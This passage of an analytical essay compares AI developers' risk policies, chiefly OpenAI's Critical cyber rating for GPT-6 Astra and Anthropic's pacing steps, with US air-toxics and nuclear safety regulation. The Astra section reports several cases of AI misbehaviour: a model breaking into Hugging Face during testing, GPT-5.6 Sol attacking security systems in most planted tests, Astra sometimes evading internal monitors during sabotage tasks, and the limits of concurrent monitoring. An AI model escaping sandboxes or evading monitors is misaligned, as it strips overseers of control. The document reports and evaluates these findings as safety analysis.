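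No scenario in Appendix A requires a delay while rivals are level with Anthropic. The first condition of the clear-lead scenario may be met, since Anthropic expects highly capable models, but the scenario also requires clear evidence that OpenAI and others won't soon have them. The scenario with safe rivals requires strong evidence that every close competitor has contained the risk. Such evidence would be hard to find, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company better than a D+ for existential safety in July. Copying a rival's better safeguard doesn't require a delay.

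The rules on marginal risk also apply only if Anthropic finds that the industry's total risk is high, and faster research alone doesn't establish that. If Anthropic reached that conclusion and went ahead partly because rivals would do so anyway, it would have to publish the comparison, and its board and the trust might have to approve it.

Anthropic nevertheless slowed down in some respects. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a set of voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving future models. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*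 (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. These steps went beyond what Appendix A required, and Anthropic can reverse them voluntarily.

### Whether one company should bind itself

The collective-action argument depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier. Stopping permanently would make the world safer only if Anthropic's own models create more risk each year than its research, example and lobbying remove from other developers' models. Nobody can measure that reduction well, and a company has obvious reasons to overestimate it. The argument is also much weaker against a short delay, which would reduce Anthropic's influence only slightly.

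Amodei's case for a large d is what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Anthropic adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. But companies can copy weaker rules too, as the spread of clauses about careless rivals suggests. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

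Another defence is that strict promises give a company a reason not to admit that it has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, under the old policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Nine months later, when the declaration would not force a delay, it declared a threshold met before any single model had clearly met it. This is consistent with the defence, though companies also have legal reasons to disclose such things in a prospectus. It also shows the weakness of relaxing the promises, because Anthropic made the declaration easier partly by attaching fewer consequences to it.

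Critics of the rewrite mainly complain that Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many people had relied on the old promises in making important decisions. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought the commitments were more binding than they were. His reply shows that Anthropic had reserved the right to change course, but people had some reason to expect it to wait until a careless rival made that necessary, and by its own account it acted before that happened.

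A second complaint is that the policy requires delay mainly from a developer with a clear lead, which is rare in a close race. Anthropic can answer that it slowed down voluntarily in November. This is good evidence of its intentions at the time, especially as Mowshowitz had concluded from its October prospectus that it would not slow down alone. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if waiting threatened its business, since a six-week delay is minor compared with losing the lead.

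Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even the voluntary steps hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, Claude might need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add at most 84 days. Amodei calls the waiting period a small first step and an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time. For legislation, Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, which would add as many as 540 days over the same six generations but would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

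## OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, three months before Anthropic chose to slow down, OpenAI delayed a model then called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's rules call for stronger precautions as models become more dangerous. The company gave Astra the Critical rating on September 1 and released it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

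### High and Critical capability

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal |
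| What OpenAI fears | Many more attacks of existing kinds | A catastrophe caused by one person or group, for example through military or industrial systems |
| What OpenAI requires | Security for the weights, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard of protection would be |

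OpenAI protects a Critical model during development because such a model could be dangerous before any customer uses it. A model that can break into well-protected systems might also escape its sandbox, the sealed environment where OpenAI runs it, or disable the software that monitors it. OpenAI warns that models able to do this could compromise the company's ability to track and limit every other risk.

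### What counts as sufficient

At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI does not say how much risk may remain. In the earlier notation, it promises that R(c, m) will not exceed T without giving a value for T.

Under OpenAI's procedure, staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure them and what result would be good enough. They put this in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stricter conditions, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI therefore has to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but it can choose the mark for each release and doesn't have to publish it.

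*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, objects that sufficiently minimising the risk "sounds necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level". This requirement applies to every model, so OpenAI's staff can't use it to determine how much stronger the safeguards for a Critical model must be.

Such a goal can still become stricter as models become more dangerous, but only if the tolerance stays the same from one model to the next. OpenAI hasn't stated its tolerance, so outsiders can't check whether it stays the same.

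### From doubt to release in four weeks

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training.

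OpenAI had already tightened some controls after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. After that incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28.

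OpenAI was rewriting the framework that month, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin.

OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it still rated Astra under the April 2025 version. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its precautions from training to release. It appears not to have replaced the framework by early December.

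It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development. It continued some work on Astra throughout August, before it had published any standard for Critical models. The company could argue that the rule did not yet apply, because at that point it had only failed to rule out Critical capability. When it confirmed the rating on September 1, it also said that the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against well-protected critical systems, and to detect and contain dangerous actions by the model itself.

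On this reading, a company that reaches Critical has to stop only if it confirms the rating before it has written the standard, which gives it a reason to finish the standard before confirming the rating. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter on this point, because doubt alone was enough to trigger the next set of safeguards. But OpenAI's framework also calls for extra safeguards during development when the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and OpenAI began adding them within a day.

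### Evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the model had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra defeated the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later realised that the version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It defeated the operating system within 12 hours.

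Results from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17 to 39 percent. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category.

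OpenAI could have used these results to argue that Astra was only High, since the first definition of Critical requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems". It chose Critical, despite the longer delay and more expensive safeguards. This is some evidence that a company will hold itself to a demanding threshold, at least when it thinks it can meet the requirements within weeks.

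### Access limits and monitoring

OpenAI had to guard against both people who would misuse Astra and harmful actions by Astra itself.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added separate classifiers that can block an answer. It also limits what most customers can do with the model. In OpenAI's test of requests to write code demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable, Astra completes 2.4 percent with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security professionals. OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then give more defenders access.

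This arrangement lets defenders use abilities that would be dangerous to release to everyone, but it makes vetting one of the most important safeguards. Anthropic's experience with contractors shows how vetting can fail. OpenAI lists attackers who take over a trusted user's account among the threats, and it requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security.

OpenAI relies mainly on training to prevent harmful actions by the model, with monitoring as a second layer. In one test, it gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a planted opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did. The monitoring system checks the model's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. Because it runs alongside the model, a harmful action can happen before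 the monitoring system responds. For some requests through OpenAI's API, it can send an alert but can't automatically stop the work.

Astra's greater ability also made this monitoring less reliable. Astra followed OpenAI's instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning of similar length. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in code, and Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. But the same monitor may be a weaker safeguard when a company uses it on a more capable model.

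### Why OpenAI considered the safeguards enough

Much of OpenAI's published case compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber requests designed to get past its training, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

These comparisons show that the safeguards improved, but they don't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, or almost fivefold. If the expected harm from each successful request grew more than fivefold, the risk would still have risen, other things being equal. GPT-5.6 Sol was also only a High model, so even its safeguards had never had to meet the Critical standard. (The refusal figures leave out the classifiers, which would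 catch some of the remaining requests.)

OpenAI had some more direct evidence. Four outside companies with special access looked for ways past the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new methods that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. It also tested its safeguards against the Hugging Face incident and concluded that those already in its public products would have prevented the incident.

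The behaviour tests are weaker evidence. The April 2025 forum post argued that a model might misbehave so rarely that tests would miss it. For example, 300 tests without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 1 percent. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to acknowledge that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

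OpenAI gave no figure for the residual risk when it announced that the safeguards were sufficient. The full Safeguards Report is confidential, partly because its details could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold parts of it, but OpenAI could state how much risk it was willing to accept without revealing how to defeat any safeguard.

### The UK test of December 2026

On December 1, the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test of Astra's capability on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy did not contain a deliberate weakness for models to find.

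The institute tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI also rates as Critical. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
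| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78 percent, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding all twelve times.

Several conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards makes sense in a test of capability, because it shows what an attacker could do after stealing the weights or getting past the filters. The lack of defenders and the head start are more serious limitations. A real security team might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour run. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages, its failures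 show that those advantages alone were not enough.

The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results are most relevant to the second definition of Critical, which concerns new attacks on well-protected targets. According to the institute, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do before in its simulated networks.

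The results show how fast OpenAI's safeguards have to improve, but not whether they are sufficient, because the institute tested the models without them. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job as GPT-6 Astra in about a third of the time and for about 40 percent of the cost. Both models are rated Critical, which is the highest level, so there is no further threshold at which OpenAI would add more protection. It has to notice the increase in capability when it assesses each new release.

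### How Anthropic treats similar models

Anthropic's models have also made rapid progress in hacking. In April 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier and easier test by the AI Security Institute, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The test is a simulated 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute later found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level.

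OpenAI's and Anthropic's main safety policies differ on models that can help hackers. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for any model the company rates as High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI has had such models since February 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves cyberattacks by human users to a separate framework. If the same model moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, its risk would stay the same, but its ability to help hackers would no longer trigger safeguards under the company's main policy. Some duties might still apply under Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems.

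One can reasonably argue that cyberattacks are less serious than biological weapons. The April 2025 forum post describes cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes if a company can withdraw the model, because people would probably notice small attacks before large ones. But a company can't withdraw a model once someone has stolen its weights. OpenAI is also more worried about cyberattacks than the post is, and its scenarios for Astra include disruption of critical infrastructure and an intrusion into the international financial system that causes billions of dollars in losses.

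OpenAI and Anthropic control access in similar ways. OpenAI offers Astra's most dangerous abilities only to vetted users, and Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to invited users while releasing the more heavily filtered Fable 5 to the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic differed more in how they handled internal use in August 2026. OpenAI was pausing some work on Astra, while Anthropic reported using Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding and other internal work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, although it had become less confident in its assessments because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. Both companies could be following their own rules. It is unclear whether either Anthropic model would count as Critical by OpenAI's definition, and the AI Security Institute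 has not yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models.

### Whether open-weight models let OpenAI relax

OpenAI's clause about careless rivals could become relevant if an open-weight model reached High or Critical capability. Such a model would easily meet the requirement that the rival lack comparable safeguards. The capability requirement would be harder to meet, because OpenAI would need rigorous evidence that the model had reached one of the two levels. Zero Energy suggests that Critical is a long way above High, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates as High, failed every attempt.

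An open-weight model could more plausibly reach High than Critical. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards "in that capability area" when a rival has a High or Critical system. Read literally, it could let OpenAI relax its safeguards for Astra, which is Critical, in response to an open-weight model that is only High. The main obstacle would be the condition that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Attackers who need Astra's abilities can't get them from a weaker model, so the safeguards that block access to those abilities would remain mostly as useful as before.

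A low price doesn't necessarily make a weaker model a good substitute. The expected cost of a successful attack is

cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose an open-weight model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds once in 100 attempts against a well-protected network. A success would then cost $500 on average, about three times what GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy, and each failure would give defenders another chance to notice. If the same model succeeded half the time against a poorly protected network, a success there would cost only $10. OpenAI would therefore have a better argument for relaxing its protections against simple attacks, which people could already carry out with the open-weight model, than for widening access to the abilities that made Astra Critical.

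## US limits on toxic air pollutants

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves how much risk to accept from their models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes that decision for toxic air pollution in the United States, under section 112 of the Clean Air Act. Since 1990 the law has combined a comparison with peers and an absolute standard. Factories must first match the cleanest factories of their type, and EPA then checks whether the remaining pollution is too dangerous. Lawyers call these two approaches technology-based and risk-based regulation.

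### An absolute standard without a number

Congress at first set only an absolute standard. From 1970, EPA had to list hazardous air pollutants and limit each one to a level that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Congress did not define an ample margin. EPA listed only eight pollutants in the next twenty years, according to *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these rules.

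Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, helps explain the delay. It causes cancer, and EPA could not identify any level of exposure that was completely safe. Read strictly, the law seemed to require zero emissions, which might have closed the whole industry. In 1976 EPA instead required plants to cut emissions as far as the best available technology allowed, which it expected to be 95 percent. It had estimated that uncontrolled plants caused up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them, so up to one a year might remain. EPA did not explain whether that was an ample margin of safety.

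An environmental group sued, and EPA settled by proposing stricter limits in 1977, with zero emissions as an eventual goal. It then took no final action for more than seven years and withdrew the proposal in 1985, partly because of the cost. Another group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, challenged the withdrawal. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected both the group's argument for zero emissions and EPA's reliance on the best available technology. The court held that EPA first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, looking only at health. It could then consider cost and feasibility when deciding how much stricter to make the limits.

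In *Vinyl Chloride*, Marchant and Brownell (1989) blame the programme's troubles on a fundamental dispute over which factors EPA could consider and how much risk was acceptable. In the earlier notation, Congress had required R ≤ T without specifying T. Environmental groups could argue that T was zero, while EPA could avoid choosing a value by requiring whatever emission cuts technology could achieve.

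### The benzene figures

EPA finally chose numbers in a rule on benzene, another gas that causes cancer. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) sets two goals:

- The most exposed person near a plant should have a lifetime cancer risk from its emissions of no more than about 1 in 10,000.
- As many people as possible should have a risk of no more than about 1 in a million.

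EPA uses the first figure to help decide whether the risk is acceptable, without considering cost. It uses the second to help decide whether to reduce the risk further, and at that stage it does consider cost. (British regulators also pair an upper limit with a much lower level in their tolerability limits for nuclear power.) EPA calculates the risk for someone who breathes the highest concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years. Averaged over that time, 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 700,000 a year.

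EPA surveyed other risks in society to set these figures, rather than deriving them from a theory of acceptable risk. Those risks ranged from a 1 in 10 to a 1 in 10 million lifetime chance of premature death, and EPA concluded that no single factor could define what was acceptable. A limit of 1 in 10,000 fell within that range and was consistent with many of its earlier decisions.

The EPA treats a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 as a presumptive limit, not a rigid one, because estimates of such risk are so uncertain. It also considers the strength of the evidence and the expected number of cancers, so a small risk to each person may be unacceptable if many people face it.

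Using these figures, EPA could justify not requiring more controls at plants making ethylbenzene and styrene. The highest lifetime risk from these plants was 2 in 100,000, and EPA expected about one cancer nationwide every 300 years. More controls would have cost $200,000 a year and cut emissions by less than 1 percent. Benzene storage tanks posed risks as high as 4 in 10,000, and EPA required controls that would lower the highest risk to 3 in 100,000.

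### The 1990 reform step by step

Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990. It listed 191 pollutants itself, so EPA no longer had to establish the danger of each one before acting. For each category of plant, the process now works as follows:

1. **Set the floor.** Existing plants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12 percent in their category, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants. New plants must match the best-controlled similar plant. EPA can't consider cost at this step.
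2. **Consider going further.** EPA can require more than the floor after weighing cost, energy use and other effects.
3. **Review the residual risk.** Within eight years, EPA must examine the risk that remains. If the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is still 1 in a million or more, EPA must issue a further rule using its benzene approach, although it may decide to keep the same limits.
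4. **Review the technology.** At least every eight years, EPA must check for better methods of control and revise the standards "as necessary".

The full process applies to major sources, which can emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. EPA can set milder standards for smaller sources and doesn't have to review their residual risk.

The floor is much easier to set than a risk limit because EPA needs to know only what working plants emit, not how many people the emissions harm. But if even the best plants are dangerous, the floor will be too low. For example, if the rule for small categories were applied to the overall scores in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, it would average the best five of the nine companies and set the floor at 1.83 points, or a C-.

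### A plant that passes the first test and fails the second

Suppose that each of 50 plants uses 100 tons of a carcinogenic gas a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The best six plants, or 12 percent, capture an average of 99 percent of the gas, so every existing plant must capture at least 99 percent. A plant that just meets this standard releases 1 ton a year. EPA estimates the risk to its nearest neighbour as

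lifetime risk = tons released per year × concentration per ton × cancer risk per unit of concentration

If each ton adds 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre to the air at the nearest house, and a lifetime of breathing 1 microgram per cubic metre carries a cancer risk of 3 in 1,000, then

1 × 0.1 × 0.003 = 3 in 10,000

The plant meets the floor, but its risk is three times the presumptive limit of 1 in 10,000. To meet that limit, it would have to capture about 99.67 percent of the gas and release no more than a third of a ton. The best six plants may also exceed the limit if they are similar distances from houses.

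The last number in the calculation is the dose-response estimate, which describes how the chance of harm rises with exposure. If scientists thought the gas was 60 times less potent, the same plant's estimated risk would be 5 in a million, well within the limit, but the floor would still be 99 percent.

### How the second stage has worked

EPA has not always met the eight-year deadline. It set technology standards for 238 plants that make or use synthetic organic chemicals in 1994 but did not finish reviewing their residual risk until 2006. It found two plants at the presumptive limit of 100 in a million (1 in 10,000) and none above it, and left the rule unchanged.

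Environmental groups argued that Congress had required EPA to reduce the risk to 1 in a million. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 2008, holding that a risk above that level obliges EPA to issue a rule but doesn't determine how strict the rule must be. In practice, the limit is therefore 1 in 10,000, and 1 in a million is a goal. The groups also objected that EPA had relied on data collected by the industry's trade association, but the court denied their petition.

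EPA's first review of commercial sterilisers, also completed in 2006, required no changes either. These plants use ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas, on about half of all sterile medical devices in the United States. In 2016, EPA scientists raised their estimate of the gas's cancer potency to about 60 times the one EPA had used in 2006.

EPA therefore did a second risk review, and EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2024) tightened the limits. The agency estimated the following effects:

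| | Before the 2024 rule | With the rule fully in force |
|---|---|---|
| Highest lifetime cancer risk | 6,000 in a million | 100 in a million |
| People above 100 in a million | 19,000 | 0 |
| People at or above 1 in a million | 8.5 million | 0.7 to 1.4 million |
| Expected cancers per year | 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

With the old potency estimate, the highest risk would have been about 100 in a million, at the presumptive limit. The new estimate put the risk from the same emissions at 60 times that limit. Comparing sterilisers with each other would not have revealed this, because the new estimate applied to all of them.

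The rule would cost the industry about $74 million a year, or roughly $100 million for each cancer prevented. In its first step, EPA protects the most exposed individuals regardless of cost, even if a rule prevents few cancers for the money, as this one seems to. At a lifetime risk of 6,000 in a million, about one person in 167 would get cancer from the plant. EPA also noted that some sterilisers already used the necessary controls.

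### Exemptions and a proposed repeal

In July 2025 President Trump gave 41 sterilisers two more years to comply, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. Lipton and Joselow (2026) report in *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* that he exempted 202 facilities in various industries from new clean-air rules. The law allows exemptions when national security requires them and the necessary technology isn't available. According to their investigation, the equipment was readily available and companies gave few details to support their security claims.

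One exempted steriliser, near Richmond, Virginia, accidentally released 580 pounds of ethylene oxide in April 2026. Its state permit allows 400 pounds a year. The new federal rule might not have prevented the leak, because some of the rule's deadlines were not until 2027.

EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), a proposal published in March, would remove the risk-based limits. EPA now argues that Congress authorised only one risk review for each category of plant. The law explicitly requires repeated technology reviews but sets a single deadline for the risk review, and EPA thinks repeated risk reviews would leave companies uncertain about what they must do. In 2024 EPA had reasoned that nothing in the law prohibited a second risk review. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026) notes that EPA has to infer the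 new restriction from the law's language and structure.

If EPA's new reading is right, the absolute standard protects people only as well as the science available at the first review allowed. The 2006 decision on sterilisers would stand even though EPA has since raised its estimate of the gas's potency 60-fold. EPA could still tighten the rules through technology reviews, and it kept most of the 2024 limits that came from one. But sterilisers that use at least 30 tons of the gas a year would have to remove only 99.9 percent of it from their main chamber vents instead of 99.99 percent, so they could release ten times as much from those vents.

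EPA also questions the potency estimate, saying that different statistical choices could have reduced it to as little as a fifth of its value. That alone would not make the old emissions acceptable, because the risk would fall from 6,000 in a million to 1,200 in a million, still twelve times the presumptive limit. A larger revision could change the result, and EPA has asked for new evidence. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's use of the estimate in a rule for chemical plants, after companies argued for an alternative from Texas's environmental regulator.

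The Heritage Foundation (2026) supports the repeal and calls the benefits of the 2024 rule "dubious, likely nonexistent". The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026) argues that the proposal is flawed on legal and health grounds and asks EPA to withdraw it. Lawsuits over the 2024 rule were on hold when EPA made the proposal. EPA appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

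### What a similar system for AI would need

Congress started with technology, so EPA could reduce pollution without first settling how much risk was acceptable. An AI regulator could do the same where auditors can measure a safeguard's performance, such as how often a filter blocks harmful requests. The regulator could require every developer to match the best few, and could examine the remaining risk later.

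That later examination would be much harder for AI than for air pollution. EPA can measure what a plant releases, and its 2024 rule requires most sterilisers to monitor their emissions continuously (the 2026 proposal would make this optional). An AI developer would have to know how many harmful uses get past its safeguards. Anthropic could not have known this while its filters and logging were off for contractors.

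People outside EPA also need its cancer-risk estimates. Mulkey (2026) reports in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that communities have used these estimates for decades to hold polluters accountable, but that this year's are missing.

AI also has nothing like a dose-response estimate. Scientists estimated the potency of ethylene oxide from cancers among exposed workers, and even with such data their estimate rose 60-fold. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes from which to calculate how much a given amount of help from a model raises the risk. An AI regulator would have to rely more on experiments and expert judgement, and allow for larger errors.

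The regulator would also need the authority to set a limit, demand data and repeat the risk review when the evidence changes. EPA's dispute over sterilisers shows why the law should explicitly grant the power to repeat a review. Reviews would have to happen far more often than every eight years, since Anthropic's models have already become too capable for many of its tests.

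## Safety goals for nuclear power

Like EPA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, inherited a safety standard that Congress had not defined. The standard, set in 1954, was "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power. Regulators relied on cautious design and several layers of protection, and did not estimate the remaining risk. They had no method for doing so until 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official NRC history. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety urged it to consider numerical goals. The NRC adopted two in 1986.

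### From a principle to two numbers

The NRC began with two principles. The first is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. The second is that its risk to society should be comparable to or less than the risk from competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

The advisory committee had proposed a figure for the comparison with rivals in 1980. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and suggested that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output. But the NRC's final figures don't refer to coal. They compare a plant's risk with the dangers its neighbours already face:

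- For the average person within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

If the yearly risk of death is about 5 in 10,000 from accidents and 2 in 1,000 from cancer, the goals are

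0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

0.001 × 2/1,000 = 2 in a million a year

The NRC chose 0.1 percent because it judged that, at this level, people near a plant would have no special concern about living there. It added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many in the industry had wanted 1 percent. Before deciding, the NRC held two workshops with industry, academics and public interest groups, and tried out a draft for two years.

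### Limits on core damage and early release

Checking a plant directly against these goals means predicting the weather, the evacuation and the health of thousands of people. The NRC therefore uses two simpler limits. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats after losing its cooling, should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 years.

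The limits fit together as follows:

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

1/100,000 × 5% = 5 in 10 million

1/10,000 × 2% = 2 in a million

The first line assumes that the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, fails early in one out of ten core damage accidents. The second shows that a plant within the release limit meets the goal for prompt deaths if such a release has no more than a 5 percent chance of killing the average person within a mile. The third shows that a plant within the core damage limit meets the cancer goal if an accident gives the average person within 10 miles no more than a 2 percent chance of fatal cancer.

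In 1986 the NRC had proposed an earlier working limit, under which a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". Its staff concluded in 1993 that, under any definition, this limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. The commission stopped looking for a definition because a working limit was not supposed to become a new policy.

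By 1990 reactor designers were aiming for core damage less than once in 100,000 years. The NRC applauded them and expected new reactors to be safer than old ones, but it refused to make the designers' target a requirement. Its limit therefore didn't depend on how safe the industry's designs were, and would not have loosened if the industry had become more careless.

### An event tree in numbers

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often core damage would happen. They list the events that could start an accident, then build an event tree that follows each one through the plant's safety systems and assigns a probability to every success or failure. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

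Here is one branch of an event tree, with invented figures:

| Event | Chance | Frequency of the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | 1 in 20 a year | 1 in 20 years |
| Both backup generators fail | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 50,000 years |
| Steam-driven cooling fails before power returns (core damage) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500,000 years |
| The containment fails early (large early release) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million years |

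This sequence uses up 2 percent of the limit on core damage. The engineers then repeat the calculation for burst pipes, fires, earthquakes and other starting events, and add up the results.

The figure for the generators assumes that each fails one time in 50 and that the failures are independent, so both fail one time in 50 × 50, or 2,500. Suppose instead that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or contaminated fuel. The chance that both fail is then

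1/50 × 1/10 + (1/50 × 9/10)² ≈ 1 in 430

Core damage by this route becomes almost six times as likely, at about once in 86,000 years, which is 12 percent of the limit. The NRC's advisers thought no single issue should account for more than about 10 percent of any goal, so this plant would have a problem that the first calculation did not show.

### Where the numbers fail

The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan had a common cause of this kind. An earthquake cut off outside power, the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Leaving a scenario out of an event tree in effect gives it a probability of zero. Analysts can include floods, but they have to think of them and judge how high the water might rise.

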